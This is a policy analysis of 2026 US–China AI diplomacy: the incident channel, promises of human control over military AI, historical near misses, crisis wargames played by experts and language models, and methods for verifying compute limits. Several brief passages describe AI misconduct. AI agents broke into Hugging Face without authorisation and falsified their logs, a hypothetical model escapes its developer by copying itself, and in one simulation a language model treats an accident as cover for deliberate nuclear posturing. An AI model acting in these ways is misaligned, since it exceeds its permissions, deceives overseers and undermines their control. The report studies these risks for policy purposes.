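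Six days later the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he sat between Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The Straits Times notes that their departments had helped draft the rules.

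The most striking result of the meeting comes from one man's account. On 20 November Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne quotes him putting it in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

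These promises differ in scope. The first would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the other two would allow that drone as long as a person had ordered the operation it belonged to. Even the first doesn't define involvement. An officer who approves each of a machine's recommendations within seconds is involved but has little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two governments define which decisions must stay with people.

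Beijing's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), covers the subject in one sentence, in which Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. He doesn't mention military decisions there, and he is giving his view of what the countries should do rather than reporting an agreement.

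VOA adds that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. The leaders were willing to put other sensitive matters in writing that week. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement in Shenzhen that covered nuclear risk reduction, United Nations reform, energy supplies and international courts, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

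Bessent probably didn't invent the understanding. Beijing had accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons in 2024, and a denial from Beijing would have embarrassed him. But Xi may have agreed only to something general, which Bessent then made more specific on television. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

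| Result | Who confirms it | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Both governments | Declaratory commitment |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Both governments | None, since it commits them only to talk |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Both governments, as something to be set up | Channel |
| Exchange of testing methods, November 2026 | Bessent, as an expectation | None so far |
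| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent | Declaratory commitment, if Beijing agrees that it made one |

No result reaches the top rung, a verifiable limit.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The Soviet and American governments had their hotline working ten weeks after they signed the agreement in June 1963. Almost ten weeks after the September summit, the US and China had not announced who would run the AI channel or what they would report through it. The comparison is a little harsh, because the 1963 agreement already specified the equipment and the cable route. The September text is closer to the American proposal of December 1962, which took six months to become an agreement. The Straits Times says the two sides agreed in principle to "explore" a mechanism, which is weaker than the wording either government published.

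Who could staff the channel depends on what each government can learn from its own companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents. He suggested that technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators could then run the channel. Without such rules, officials in Washington might learn about an escaped AI agent from the news, at the same time as officials in Beijing.

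Experts disagree about what the two sides should report. Triolo would start with an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. The breach in Australia wouldn't meet Triolo's as he words it, because it happened in a third country. A low threshold would produce many messages about small break-ins, and officials might stop reading them carefully. If the threshold were high, the channel might go unused until something terrible happened, and nobody would have had practice in using it.

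Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The main difficulty for a government that receives a message is telling the two apart. If Washington reports that an American AI agent has accidentally broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing has to decide whether to believe it. The technical details that would make the report convincing might also reveal how the agent got in. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tension is high, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

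The channel might not work in a confrontation. Military lines between the two countries have often failed at such moments, including after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. A channel run by technical staff might look less political and so survive longer, but it would also have less authority. Sisson thinks an incident that affected nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly, and for that the technicians would need a senior official they could call.

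Both governments had promised a session of the dialogue by the end of November, but neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions one. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents don't have to step into every dispute. By that standard, the AI agreements have achieved very little so far.

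### Did the scares cause the agreements?

The scares may not have produced the agreements, since a trade truce, three summits and a growing friendship between the two presidents also preceded them. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, credits the leaders. He counts three meetings and five telephone calls since Trump's return to office and calls their relationship the most valuable strategic asset the two countries have. Wang's job includes praising Xi, so he would credit the leaders whatever the cause. But two governments that announce eight results at a time could plausibly have included an AI dialogue without a scare.

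The meeting between Trump and Xi in South Korea in October 2025 helps to separate the two explanations. They were already on good terms and had just called a truce in their trade war. The Chinese side raised AI, but nothing came of it. If good relations were enough, the dialogue should have started then. Seven months later, after Mythos, American officials were raising the subject themselves. A single comparison can't settle the matter, because other things changed too. By September 2026, Trump had committed himself further to his friendship with Xi, and the two sides had set up a Board of Trade and other groups into which an AI dialogue fitted easily.

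The officials' statements linking the discussions to Mythos are also some evidence. They described the connection in May, before anyone knew that an agreement would follow, so their account is more useful than one from a memoir. But they had an interest in making the policy look like a response to events, since the alternative was to admit that the administration had neglected the subject for a year.

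The evidence on the summer's incidents is weaker. Experts cite them as examples of what the channel would be for, but Xinhua's list of results does not mention them. They hit an American-based company and an Australian government site, with no known harm to China. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the crises that produced rules had hurt the major powers about equally, and these incidents did not. On the other hand, nobody could mistake them for an attack by a rival, and the same was true of Chernobyl, which led to an agreement on reporting accidents. The incidents may only have made it easier for Bessent to justify a channel he already wanted.

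Beijing's motives are less clear. Xi had favoured a channel since 2023, so his support hardly depended on Mythos. His government also had a strong reason to please Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to stop new export controls from escalating and sees Trump as its best option for doing so. Beijing gave up little by agreeing to talk about AI, and the agreement gave Trump a success to announce.

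The Mythos alarm probably brought the September agreement forward, mainly by changing minds in Washington, which had been less interested than Beijing. It did not change the administration's goals. In Shenzhen Trump called AI "almost completely good", and he has declared that the United States opposes any regulation that would "control or stifle" it. In Joseph Nye's terms this is simple learning. That was enough to produce the 1963 hotline, but it would not be enough to produce a limit on AI.

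### How far a scare can take them

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the results of September may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow. He points out that the United States is ahead in AI while China is close enough to believe it can catch up. To accept a limit, Washington would therefore have to give up its lead, and Beijing would have to give up its chance of overtaking. A scare would not remove either reason for refusing, and it might strengthen both, because governments want to be the first to have a model capable enough to frighten people.

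The missile talks of 1969 to 1972 support McGuire's view, since they succeeded only once the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. China has not come that close, at least in hardware, and Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind in chips. McGuire still sees some use in the dialogue, which could help each government understand the risks and gain some confidence in the other. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* warns that Beijing has a poor record of keeping a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity.

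His estimate came before Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi may have gone slightly further. If Bessent's account is right, they extended a promise about nuclear weapons to other military decisions, as Stokes and Remler had recommended in May. But Washington conceded little, because it had already published its own principles for military AI in 2023, which 54 other countries have endorsed. The leaders added to the second rung but got no closer to the third.

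American politics could eventually prove McGuire wrong. In May Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. By late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, was calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and her party had just won control of Congress. She is one of 435 representatives, and a domestic pause would fall short of a treaty with China. But a government that already restricted its own companies would have much more to offer in a negotiation.

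AI risk will probably have to compete for attention at the next summit between Trump and Xi, who are due to meet at the G20 in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January. According to The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026), Washington proposed new duties of up to 20 per cent on Chinese goods in late November, and Congress is considering bills to track chips. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was not trying to strangle it. The Korea Times reports that the military memorandum on preventing accidents is still unfinished. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen despite the new chip rules, which is encouraging, but it may mean only that their AI agreements are too modest to be worth sacrificing in a trade dispute.

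A war would add little on the lowest rung, where the two governments have already agreed on a channel and mainly need to make it work. Fighting could easily interrupt that. A war might turn a vague promise about human involvement into a precise one, but officials could also write a definition in peacetime. Neither Mythos nor the runaway agents moved the two governments towards a verifiable limit, and perhaps only a worse scare could. But a worse scare could also come in peacetime, when the two leaders would still be talking and neither country would have war dead.

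## What kind of AI near miss during fighting would favour agreement?

A near miss involving AI would do most to favour agreement if both governments knew about it, believed that nobody had intended it and could see how to prevent another. Few wartime accidents would meet all three conditions. The accident most likely to favour agreement is probably an AI cyber weapon spreading by itself into civilian networks in both countries. The least likely is a targeting error that kills many civilians on one side.

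Six features matter:

1. Both leaderships learn of it, because nobody draws a lesson from an event they never hear about.
2. It is clearly an accident. A government that suspects an attack will fear the enemy more than the technology.
3. It endangers both sides, so both have something to gain from preventing another.
4. AI is plainly the cause. Leaders who blame a tired officer will retrain officers.
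5. The damage is small enough to forgive.
6. A specific remedy exists, so there is something to sign.

A near miss can hardly lead to an AI agreement without the first and fourth conditions. If some of the other four are missing, the rest can partly make up for them.

### Near misses that stayed secret

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and the Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer on board later recalled that the captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him down. Other veterans dispute parts of this account. The story reached the public about 40 years later.

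Kennedy can't have learned anything from the nuclear torpedo on the Soviet submarine B-59, because he died without knowing about it. But in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Vox journalist Keating (2026) discusses the hotline immediately after B-59 and writes that both sides came away wanting clearer signals.

The two leaders did know about another accident that day. An American U-2 collecting traces of Soviet nuclear tests got lost near the North Pole and strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters with nuclear-armed missiles took off to protect it. Khrushchev complained the next day that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy expressed regret in his reply and said the pilot had made a serious navigational error. In the same two messages, they began to discuss arms control. Nobody can show that the flight pushed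 them towards the hotline, but it had almost all the features that would make a near miss favour agreement: both leaders knew about it, the pilot survived, and the side that caused it explained itself within a day.

Stanislav Petrov's false alarm was more like the submarine incident. He was the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* explains that the sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from unusual clouds. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he treated the warning as false. The Soviet military kept the incident secret, and it came out only in the 1990s. NATO did not know about the alarm when it held the Able Archer exercise six weeks later.

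In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could lead to nuclear war. But Moscow is not known to have sent any message about the 1983 false alarm. Once Petrov had dismissed it, officials could tell themselves there was nothing to report.

A government at war would have better reasons to keep quiet. Reporting that its AI had nearly started a larger attack would reveal to an enemy that its sensors or weapons were unreliable, and the enemy might then try to trigger the same fault. Disclosure would not guarantee an agreement either. Brezhnev knew about the American false alarm of November 1979, and no agreement followed for years.

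### An accident that looked like an attack

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for a fighter descending to attack, but the ship's computers had recorded that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian identification code.

Washington and Tehran never agreed on what had happened. The Pentagon first said the plane had been outside the commercial air corridor and descending, but later had to correct itself. Iran called the attack deliberate. The United States expressed regret and in 1996 agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, but it never accepted legal responsibility. The captain later received a medal for his time in command, which made the American account even harder for Iranians to believe.

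The disaster may still have helped to end the Iran–Iraq war. Two weeks later Iran accepted a UN ceasefire, and some historians think its leaders did so partly because they believed the accident was deliberate and a sign that the United States was about to join the fighting openly. The disaster produced no agreement between Washington and Tehran on how to avoid another one.

Rivals can sometimes fix a problem without agreeing on who was to blame. After the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983, Reagan called the attack a massacre and Moscow said the plane had been spying. In 1985 the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan still agreed to set up direct links between their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific. The links were cheap and civilian, and nobody had to admit anything to accept them. This case suggests that a good remedy can make agreement possible despite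 a dispute about motives, at least when the remedy is a communication channel.

A government could make its claim of an accident more believable by doing something that would make no sense after a deliberate attack, such as grounding every other drone of the same type. It could also hand over the software's records, but fewer people would believe them now than might have a year ago, because the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 falsified their logs. The enemy may also have helped cause the accident. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official whom Keating interviewed, warns that an adversary could feed false data to an AI system. If a weapon fired because of such data, each side could blame the other and be partly right.

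### Why a lucky escape can make people bolder

People may draw the wrong lesson even from a widely known near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from near misses, because managers tend to count them as successes.

In an experiment that Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described in Harvard Business Review in 2011, people commanded a simulated rover on Mars. They learned that there was a 95 per cent chance of a severe sandstorm and that a storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving on carried a 38 per cent risk of disaster. Half of them also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the others. The rover's survival was some evidence that it was tougher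 than its designers thought, but hardly enough to justify such a large difference.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found a similar effect for natural disasters. People who had experienced a near miss took fewer precautions, and Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that professional risk experts did so as well as the general public. Generals and intelligence chiefs may therefore be no less likely than anyone else to be falsely reassured by a near miss.

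The effect of a near miss depends on how people see it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterwards, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. This pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. In a later hurricane experiment, people who heard about a harmless near miss prepared less than both people who heard of no near miss and people who heard about one that had done visible harm.

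This makes a completely harmless AI near miss less useful for reaching an agreement. If an officer catches an AI system's mistake in time, the military can truthfully report that human control worked, which would encourage commanders to rely on the system again. The military would find it harder to claim success if the mistake had cut power to a port for two days. The most useful accident would therefore do visible damage without killing many people. That range is narrow, as the reactions to the four deaths in Belgrade and near Hainan showed.

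None of the experiments involved an enemy, and there is no government to blame for a hurricane. Participants also weren't trying to win a war or being advised by generals. Bidgood emphasises leaders' prior beliefs, which would probably affect whether they saw a close call as proof of danger or of competence.

### Crises played by experts and by language models

Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution and their colleagues have built a game around an AI accident near Taiwan. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, report on 214 national security experts who played it in 48 teams, as advisers to the American president. The game went as follows:

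1. A large number of small Chinese militia boats gather near an American carrier group.
2. Each team decides how far to let a new AI weapon act on its own. Some teams hear that the weapon is accurate and others that it is not, and some have a better-trained crew.
3. Whatever the team advised, the president uses the weapon. It misfires and kills Chinese militiamen.
4. Each team learns at random that China is either escalating or trying to keep things as they are, and then plans a response.

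The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically detectable effect on what the experts advised in the first round, but China's behaviour affected their advice in the second. The teams knew that the killings were an accident and that an AI weapon was involved, but their next step depended on how the other side reacted. So in a real war, the injured government could have considerable influence over whether an accident led to talks or retaliation.

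Keating played a version of the game in which the participants advised Xi Jinping. They could switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of Chinese ships and had been right 95 per cent of the time in tests. Every group insisted that a person approve each decision to fire. The script had the system malfunction anyway and kill American personnel, and had politicians in Washington demand retaliation. Because these events were scripted, the game is evidence of what the players would choose but provides little evidence of what such an accident would cause.

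*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, the two opposing models announced their intentions and privately chose from 30 actions, ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation randomly replaced a model's chosen action with a harsher one. It told only that model about the accident and showed the opponent just the resulting action.

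Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent. Opponents de-escalated after a nuclear move only a quarter of the time, and no model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. The accident rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars by pushing GPT-5.2 past the extreme steps it had chosen. In several games, Claude's written reasoning described its own accident as an opportunity, and once included the line that it "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A government could be tempted to use an accident in the same way, which gives its enemy another reason to doubt any claim of an accident.

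The high rate of nuclear use in Payne's game may come partly from its design. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and let them set their own aims and describe their own moves. The players avoided war, even after one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which that state had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and can't tell which of their changes explains the difference from Payne's results. If the orders matter most, the risk would remain in a war over Taiwan, because armed forces at war usually have such orders.

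*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. When the researchers asked the same question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers matched for just 43 per cent of the escalation questions.

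That inconsistency would make it harder to prove that AI had caused an accident. Investigators can retest a failed part after a plane crash, but if a model recommends a strike once and restraint the next time, engineers may be unable to reproduce the mistake, and the enemy would have to trust their account. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier 14-day simulation that also found sudden, unpredictable escalation among eight simulated countries.

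Language models are poor stand-ins for presidents. When Lamparth and colleagues had older models play the Hoover game, GPT-4 chose 10 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. But the simulated teams behaved much the same whether their members were supposed to be pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Real leaders vary more, and their differences matter a great deal for arms control. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* also objects that work on AI and nuclear risk generally makes strong negative assumptions about the effects of uncertainty. None of these games continued into negotiations after the fighting, so they can't show whether an accident leads to an agreement. They are better evidence of how an accident might look to the other side.

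### Five possible near misses

The entries in this table are judgements, and they assume that American and Chinese forces are already killing each other. The targeting error harms people, but it could still count as a near miss if it almost leads to a wider war.

| Accident | Do both leaderships learn of it? | Clearly an accident? | Are both sides in danger? | Is AI plainly the cause? | Is the damage forgivable? | Is there a specific remedy? |
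|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone swarm attacks after a ceasefire order | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if fighting could resume | Partly | Depends on the target | Yes |
| Warning software reports a false nuclear launch | Probably only one | Yes, once known | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| A cyber agent spreads to both sides' civilian networks | Yes | Probably, if it also hurts its owner | Yes | Probably | If few people die | Partly |
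| A targeting error kills many civilians | Yes | Disputed | Mostly one | Unclear | No | Partly |
| A model escapes its developer's control | Not at first | Disputed if it reaches the enemy | Possibly | Yes | Depends on how far it gets | Not a proven one |

Suppose a ceasefire starts at noon. Ten minutes later, a swarm of Chinese drones hits an American destroyer because American jamming blocked the recall order. Washington would see the attack as a broken promise, and Beijing would blame the jamming. New ceasefires are fragile. In October 1973, the first one between Egypt and Israel broke down within hours, each side accused the other, and the American nuclear alert followed within three days.

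On the other hand, both governments would have just decided to stop fighting, so both would have a motive to accept an innocent explanation. The problem also has an obvious fix, which is to make autonomous weapons shut down unless a person regularly renews their orders. If the swarm had killed few people, such a rule could easily become part of the ceasefire terms, though each side would find it hard to check that the other's weapons followed it.

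**False launch warning.** Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that AI in warning systems could give leaders more time to decide, but could also report an attack when there is none. In a war over Taiwan, a false report would arrive while real missiles were flying, and China has missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Petrov was suspicious partly because the attack he saw made no sense in peacetime. An officer in his position during a war would have fewer grounds for doubt. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating adds that officers may question AI less than they questioned older computers.

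If the officer did dismiss the report, the enemy would probably never hear of it. The scare could influence both governments only if it went further, for example if one side dispersed its bombers and the other saw them move. The false alarms that both sides are most likely to learn from are therefore also the most likely to end in nuclear war. If both survived one, the remedy would be fairly clear, since Washington and Beijing have already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use. They could add a rule that a person must confirm any AI warning with a separate sensor before forces go on alert.

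Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two House committees practised responding to AI-backed Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a simulated Taiwan crisis. Those attacks were deliberate, and officials in a real war would assume that an attack by an AI cyber agent was too. They might doubt that if the agent also shut down hospitals and ports in the country that had released it.

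The closest precedent is the NotPetya attack of June 2017, in which a destructive program aimed at Ukraine spread around the world and even hit Russian companies, including the oil firm Rosneft. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, Moscow denied it, and no agreement followed. But the attack was deliberate, and it hurt Russia much less than it hurt Ukraine and many Western firms. An AI agent that hurt the United States and China about equally would give their leaders more similar reasons to act.

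Both governments would also have copies of the program on their own computers, so Chinese and American engineers could examine the same code and independently conclude that it had spread beyond its instructions. In most wartime accidents, the important evidence stays with the side that caused them. Stopping the program would be the hardest part, because its owner might have to reveal how the weapon worked in order to help the enemy stop it. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to create would be the natural place to exchange that information, if it was still open.

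An American strike during the war with Iran killed at least 175 people at a school in Minab, most of them children. Keating reports that nobody has yet established whether the AI systems used in the campaign played a role. He told Anderson that this question matters less than the outdated information that apparently marked the school as a military target and the Pentagon's looser approach to protecting civilians. If he is right, better data and stricter rules on protecting civilians would do more to prevent such strikes than a limit on AI.

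A similar strike on a Chinese city would fail most of the tests. The dead would all be on one side, and Beijing would have little reason to accept an explanation about software. Iran Air 655 shows how long such a dispute can last. Public anger might force the United States to change its procedures, which would be worthwhile. But an agreement with China would be unlikely.

**The escaped model.** Suppose an American company loses control of an advanced model during the war, and the model copies itself to outside computers. The company and the US government would both want to keep this secret. If Beijing found out while the model was still only on American networks, it might see a chance to gain an advantage while the United States was in trouble. If the model reached Chinese networks, Beijing would probably suspect that it was a weapon and that the escape was a cover story.

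This accident looks worse in the table than the spreading cyber agent, but it could lead to a more ambitious agreement. The other four would mostly show a need for better communication or for rules about weapons, while an escape would give leaders a direct reason to accept a verifiable limit on powerful models. They would accept one only if the escape hurt both countries and both believed that a limit could prevent another escape. The second condition may be harder to meet, because experts disagree about how to keep a very capable model under control.

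### When is a scare enough?

A simple model shows how a scare could lead to a deal in one case and not in another. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A government signs an agreement if:

(p0 − p1) × L > R + c × E

Here p0 is the chance of a shared disaster without the deal, and p1 is the chance with it. L is the loss if the disaster happens, set at 1,000 throughout. R is the advantage the government gives up by signing, c is the chance that the enemy cheats undetected, and E is the harm from that cheating.

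| Situation | Cut in risk | Benefit | Cost | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 points | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 15 | Yes |
| War | 2 points | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 10 + 0.3 × 150 = 55 | No |
| War, after a scare | 8 points | 0.08 × 1,000 = 80 | 10 + 0.3 × 150 = 55 | Yes |

War makes inspection harder, which raises the chance of undetected cheating. It also makes such cheating more harmful, because secret AI work could decide the next battle. The government signs in peacetime if it thinks the deal would cut the risk by more than 1.5 points, but in wartime the expected cut must exceed 5.5 points.

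The deal has to pass this test for both governments. If Washington concludes after a scare that the deal would cut the risk by 8 points but Beijing concludes that it would cut it by only 3, Beijing would gain 30 and give up 55, so it would refuse. If each government independently had an even chance of deciding that the deal was worth accepting, both would decide so only a quarter of the time. An accident that hurt both countries and that both could investigate would improve those odds, because the two governments would be reacting to the same evidence.

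More fear does not necessarily make a deal more attractive. Suppose the scare raises leaders' estimate of the risk without a deal from 4 per cent to 12. If they think a deal would keep the risk at 4 per cent, it would cut the risk by 8 points, and they sign. If they can't see how any deal would prevent another accident, they might put the risk with a deal at 10 per cent. The cut is then still 2 points, and both governments refuse despite their fear.

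The scare could also increase the losses from signing. An AI system that nearly caused a disaster may look capable of winning a war, as Mythos seems to have looked to some Chinese technologists. If the advantage given up rose from 10 to 40, the total loss from signing would be 85, and even an 8-point cut in risk would not be enough to outweigh it.

Governments don't calculate this neatly, and leaders who have just escaped a disaster may overestimate or underestimate the danger. But the model suggests that reducing the chance of undetected cheating could make a deal worthwhile without a bigger scare. If the two sides could lower that chance from 0.3 to 0.1, even in wartime, the expected loss from the deal would fall from 55 to 25, and a 3-point cut in risk would be enough to justify it.

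## Which AI agreements could follow a war, and what must exist beforehand?

A channel for communicating about AI accidents is the agreement most likely to follow a war over Taiwan. A verifiable limit on AI training or chips is the least likely, because each country would have to admit inspectors from a recent enemy. The inspectors would also need things like a list of each country's AI chips, which would be much easier to produce before a war than after one.

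### Channels

A communication channel costs little and requires little trust, even during fighting, because a government that receives a message can check it or ignore it. In May 2025, Indian and Pakistani officers used an old hotline to arrange a ceasefire after four days of war.

War could still make a channel harder to use. The officials who ran it might lose their posts, or their permission to talk to foreigners. Messages about escaped AI agents would be even harder to believe than in peacetime.

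Exchanging routine reports every month would teach officials what a normal message looks like and whom to ask about a strange one. They also wouldn't have to decide during a crisis whether getting in touch would look weak.

A legal rule might also help a little. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews how earlier treaties let their members leave. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a country at war cannot leave until the war ends. A similar clause could oblige the United States and China to keep their AI channel open while they fight. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear weapons treaty, and a clause cannot ensure that officials respond when the other side calls.

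After a war, the two governments could reopen their channel and extend it to accidents with military AI, which they might have seen at first hand by then. This would probably be the easiest new agreement to reach, and it would be easier still if the channel already worked.

### Promises about human control

If nobody used nuclear weapons in the war, the 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would remain largely intact, since nobody could show that either side had broken it. Washington and Beijing could repeat it at their first summit after the ceasefire. That would be an easy way to show that they were talking again, but it would add nothing to what they had agreed before the war.

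The broader promise Scott Bessent described, about human involvement in military decisions, might be broken within the first week of a war. Jamming cuts drones off from their operators. A commander then has to choose between losing the drones and letting them pick their own targets, and a commander who was losing the battle would probably let the drones pick. Each side could recover software from the other's crashed drones and publish it as proof that the other had lied.

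A second promise in the same words would achieve very little. The governments could write a more exact one, for example that a person must approve every target on land, because their officers would know by then which decisions they had handed to machines. But the weapons whose use broke the first promise might have worked well, and neither military would want to give them up while fighting could resume. It would be easier to settle the definitions in peacetime, before anyone has a successful weapon to defend.

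Limits on large-scale AI training would do little to restrict AI-guided weapons, because the software that steers a drone can be small enough to train on a few chips. Such limits are meant for the most powerful general-purpose models and are much harder to agree on than a promise.

### How inspectors could check a limit

Some of the most detailed plans for verifying compliance with limits on AI come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop companies from building AI far smarter than people. Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey the possible methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assuming that a cheating government would be willing to spend billions of dollars to hide its work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis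 and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that uses many of these methods and puts the United States and China in charge.

The draft would ban developers from using more than 10²⁴ (a million billion billion) calculations to train a model, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

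Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Under the draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, common AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared site. Each country would have 120 days to hand over a register of these sites, and would then update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. New chips are easier to track than old ones, because fewer than 20 factories make them and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines those factories use.

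Chips could also report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far it was from each server. The weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its answers. A government that extracted the key could make one chip pose as another. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a secure processor to each chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it.

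Inspectors would use cameras and seals at the declared sites to make sure that no chips left. They could also measure electricity, heat and network traffic. They still could not be certain what the chips were doing, because a determined government could disguise one kind of work as another.

To check the work itself, inspectors would ask the data centre for a log. They would rerun a sample of the logged jobs on computers that both sides trusted and compare the results. Then they would add up the hours to see whether enough were missing for an illegal training run. By the draft's assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ calculations takes one H100 about 280,000 hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. Even if inspectors could account for 98 per cent of them, the other 2 per cent would be enough for an illegal run about every two months, provided the owner could use those hours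 efficiently.

Another method limits training by slowing the connections between chips. Chips training a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips running a finished model, which mostly send out its answers. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow connections between the groups. Each group could still run existing models but would be almost useless in a large training run. Because inspectors would check cables instead of reading code, this is one of the more promising methods for countries that distrust each other. Its main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections.

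Scher and Thiergart think that governments could check many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice, if they let in enough inspectors to make up for the missing technology. But the two researchers assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A war over Taiwan would produce plenty of political will, but most would be directed at the enemy.

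### What outsiders can see

Without inspectors, governments would have to rely on spies and on national technical means such as satellites. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, its power lines and its cooling equipment, but the images wouldn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one.

The next table shows how easily governments could find chips and how quickly those chips could break the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues judged how easily the chips could be found. The times follow from their estimate that 16 chips would need two years to break the limit.

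| H100 chips at one site | Could governments find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours |
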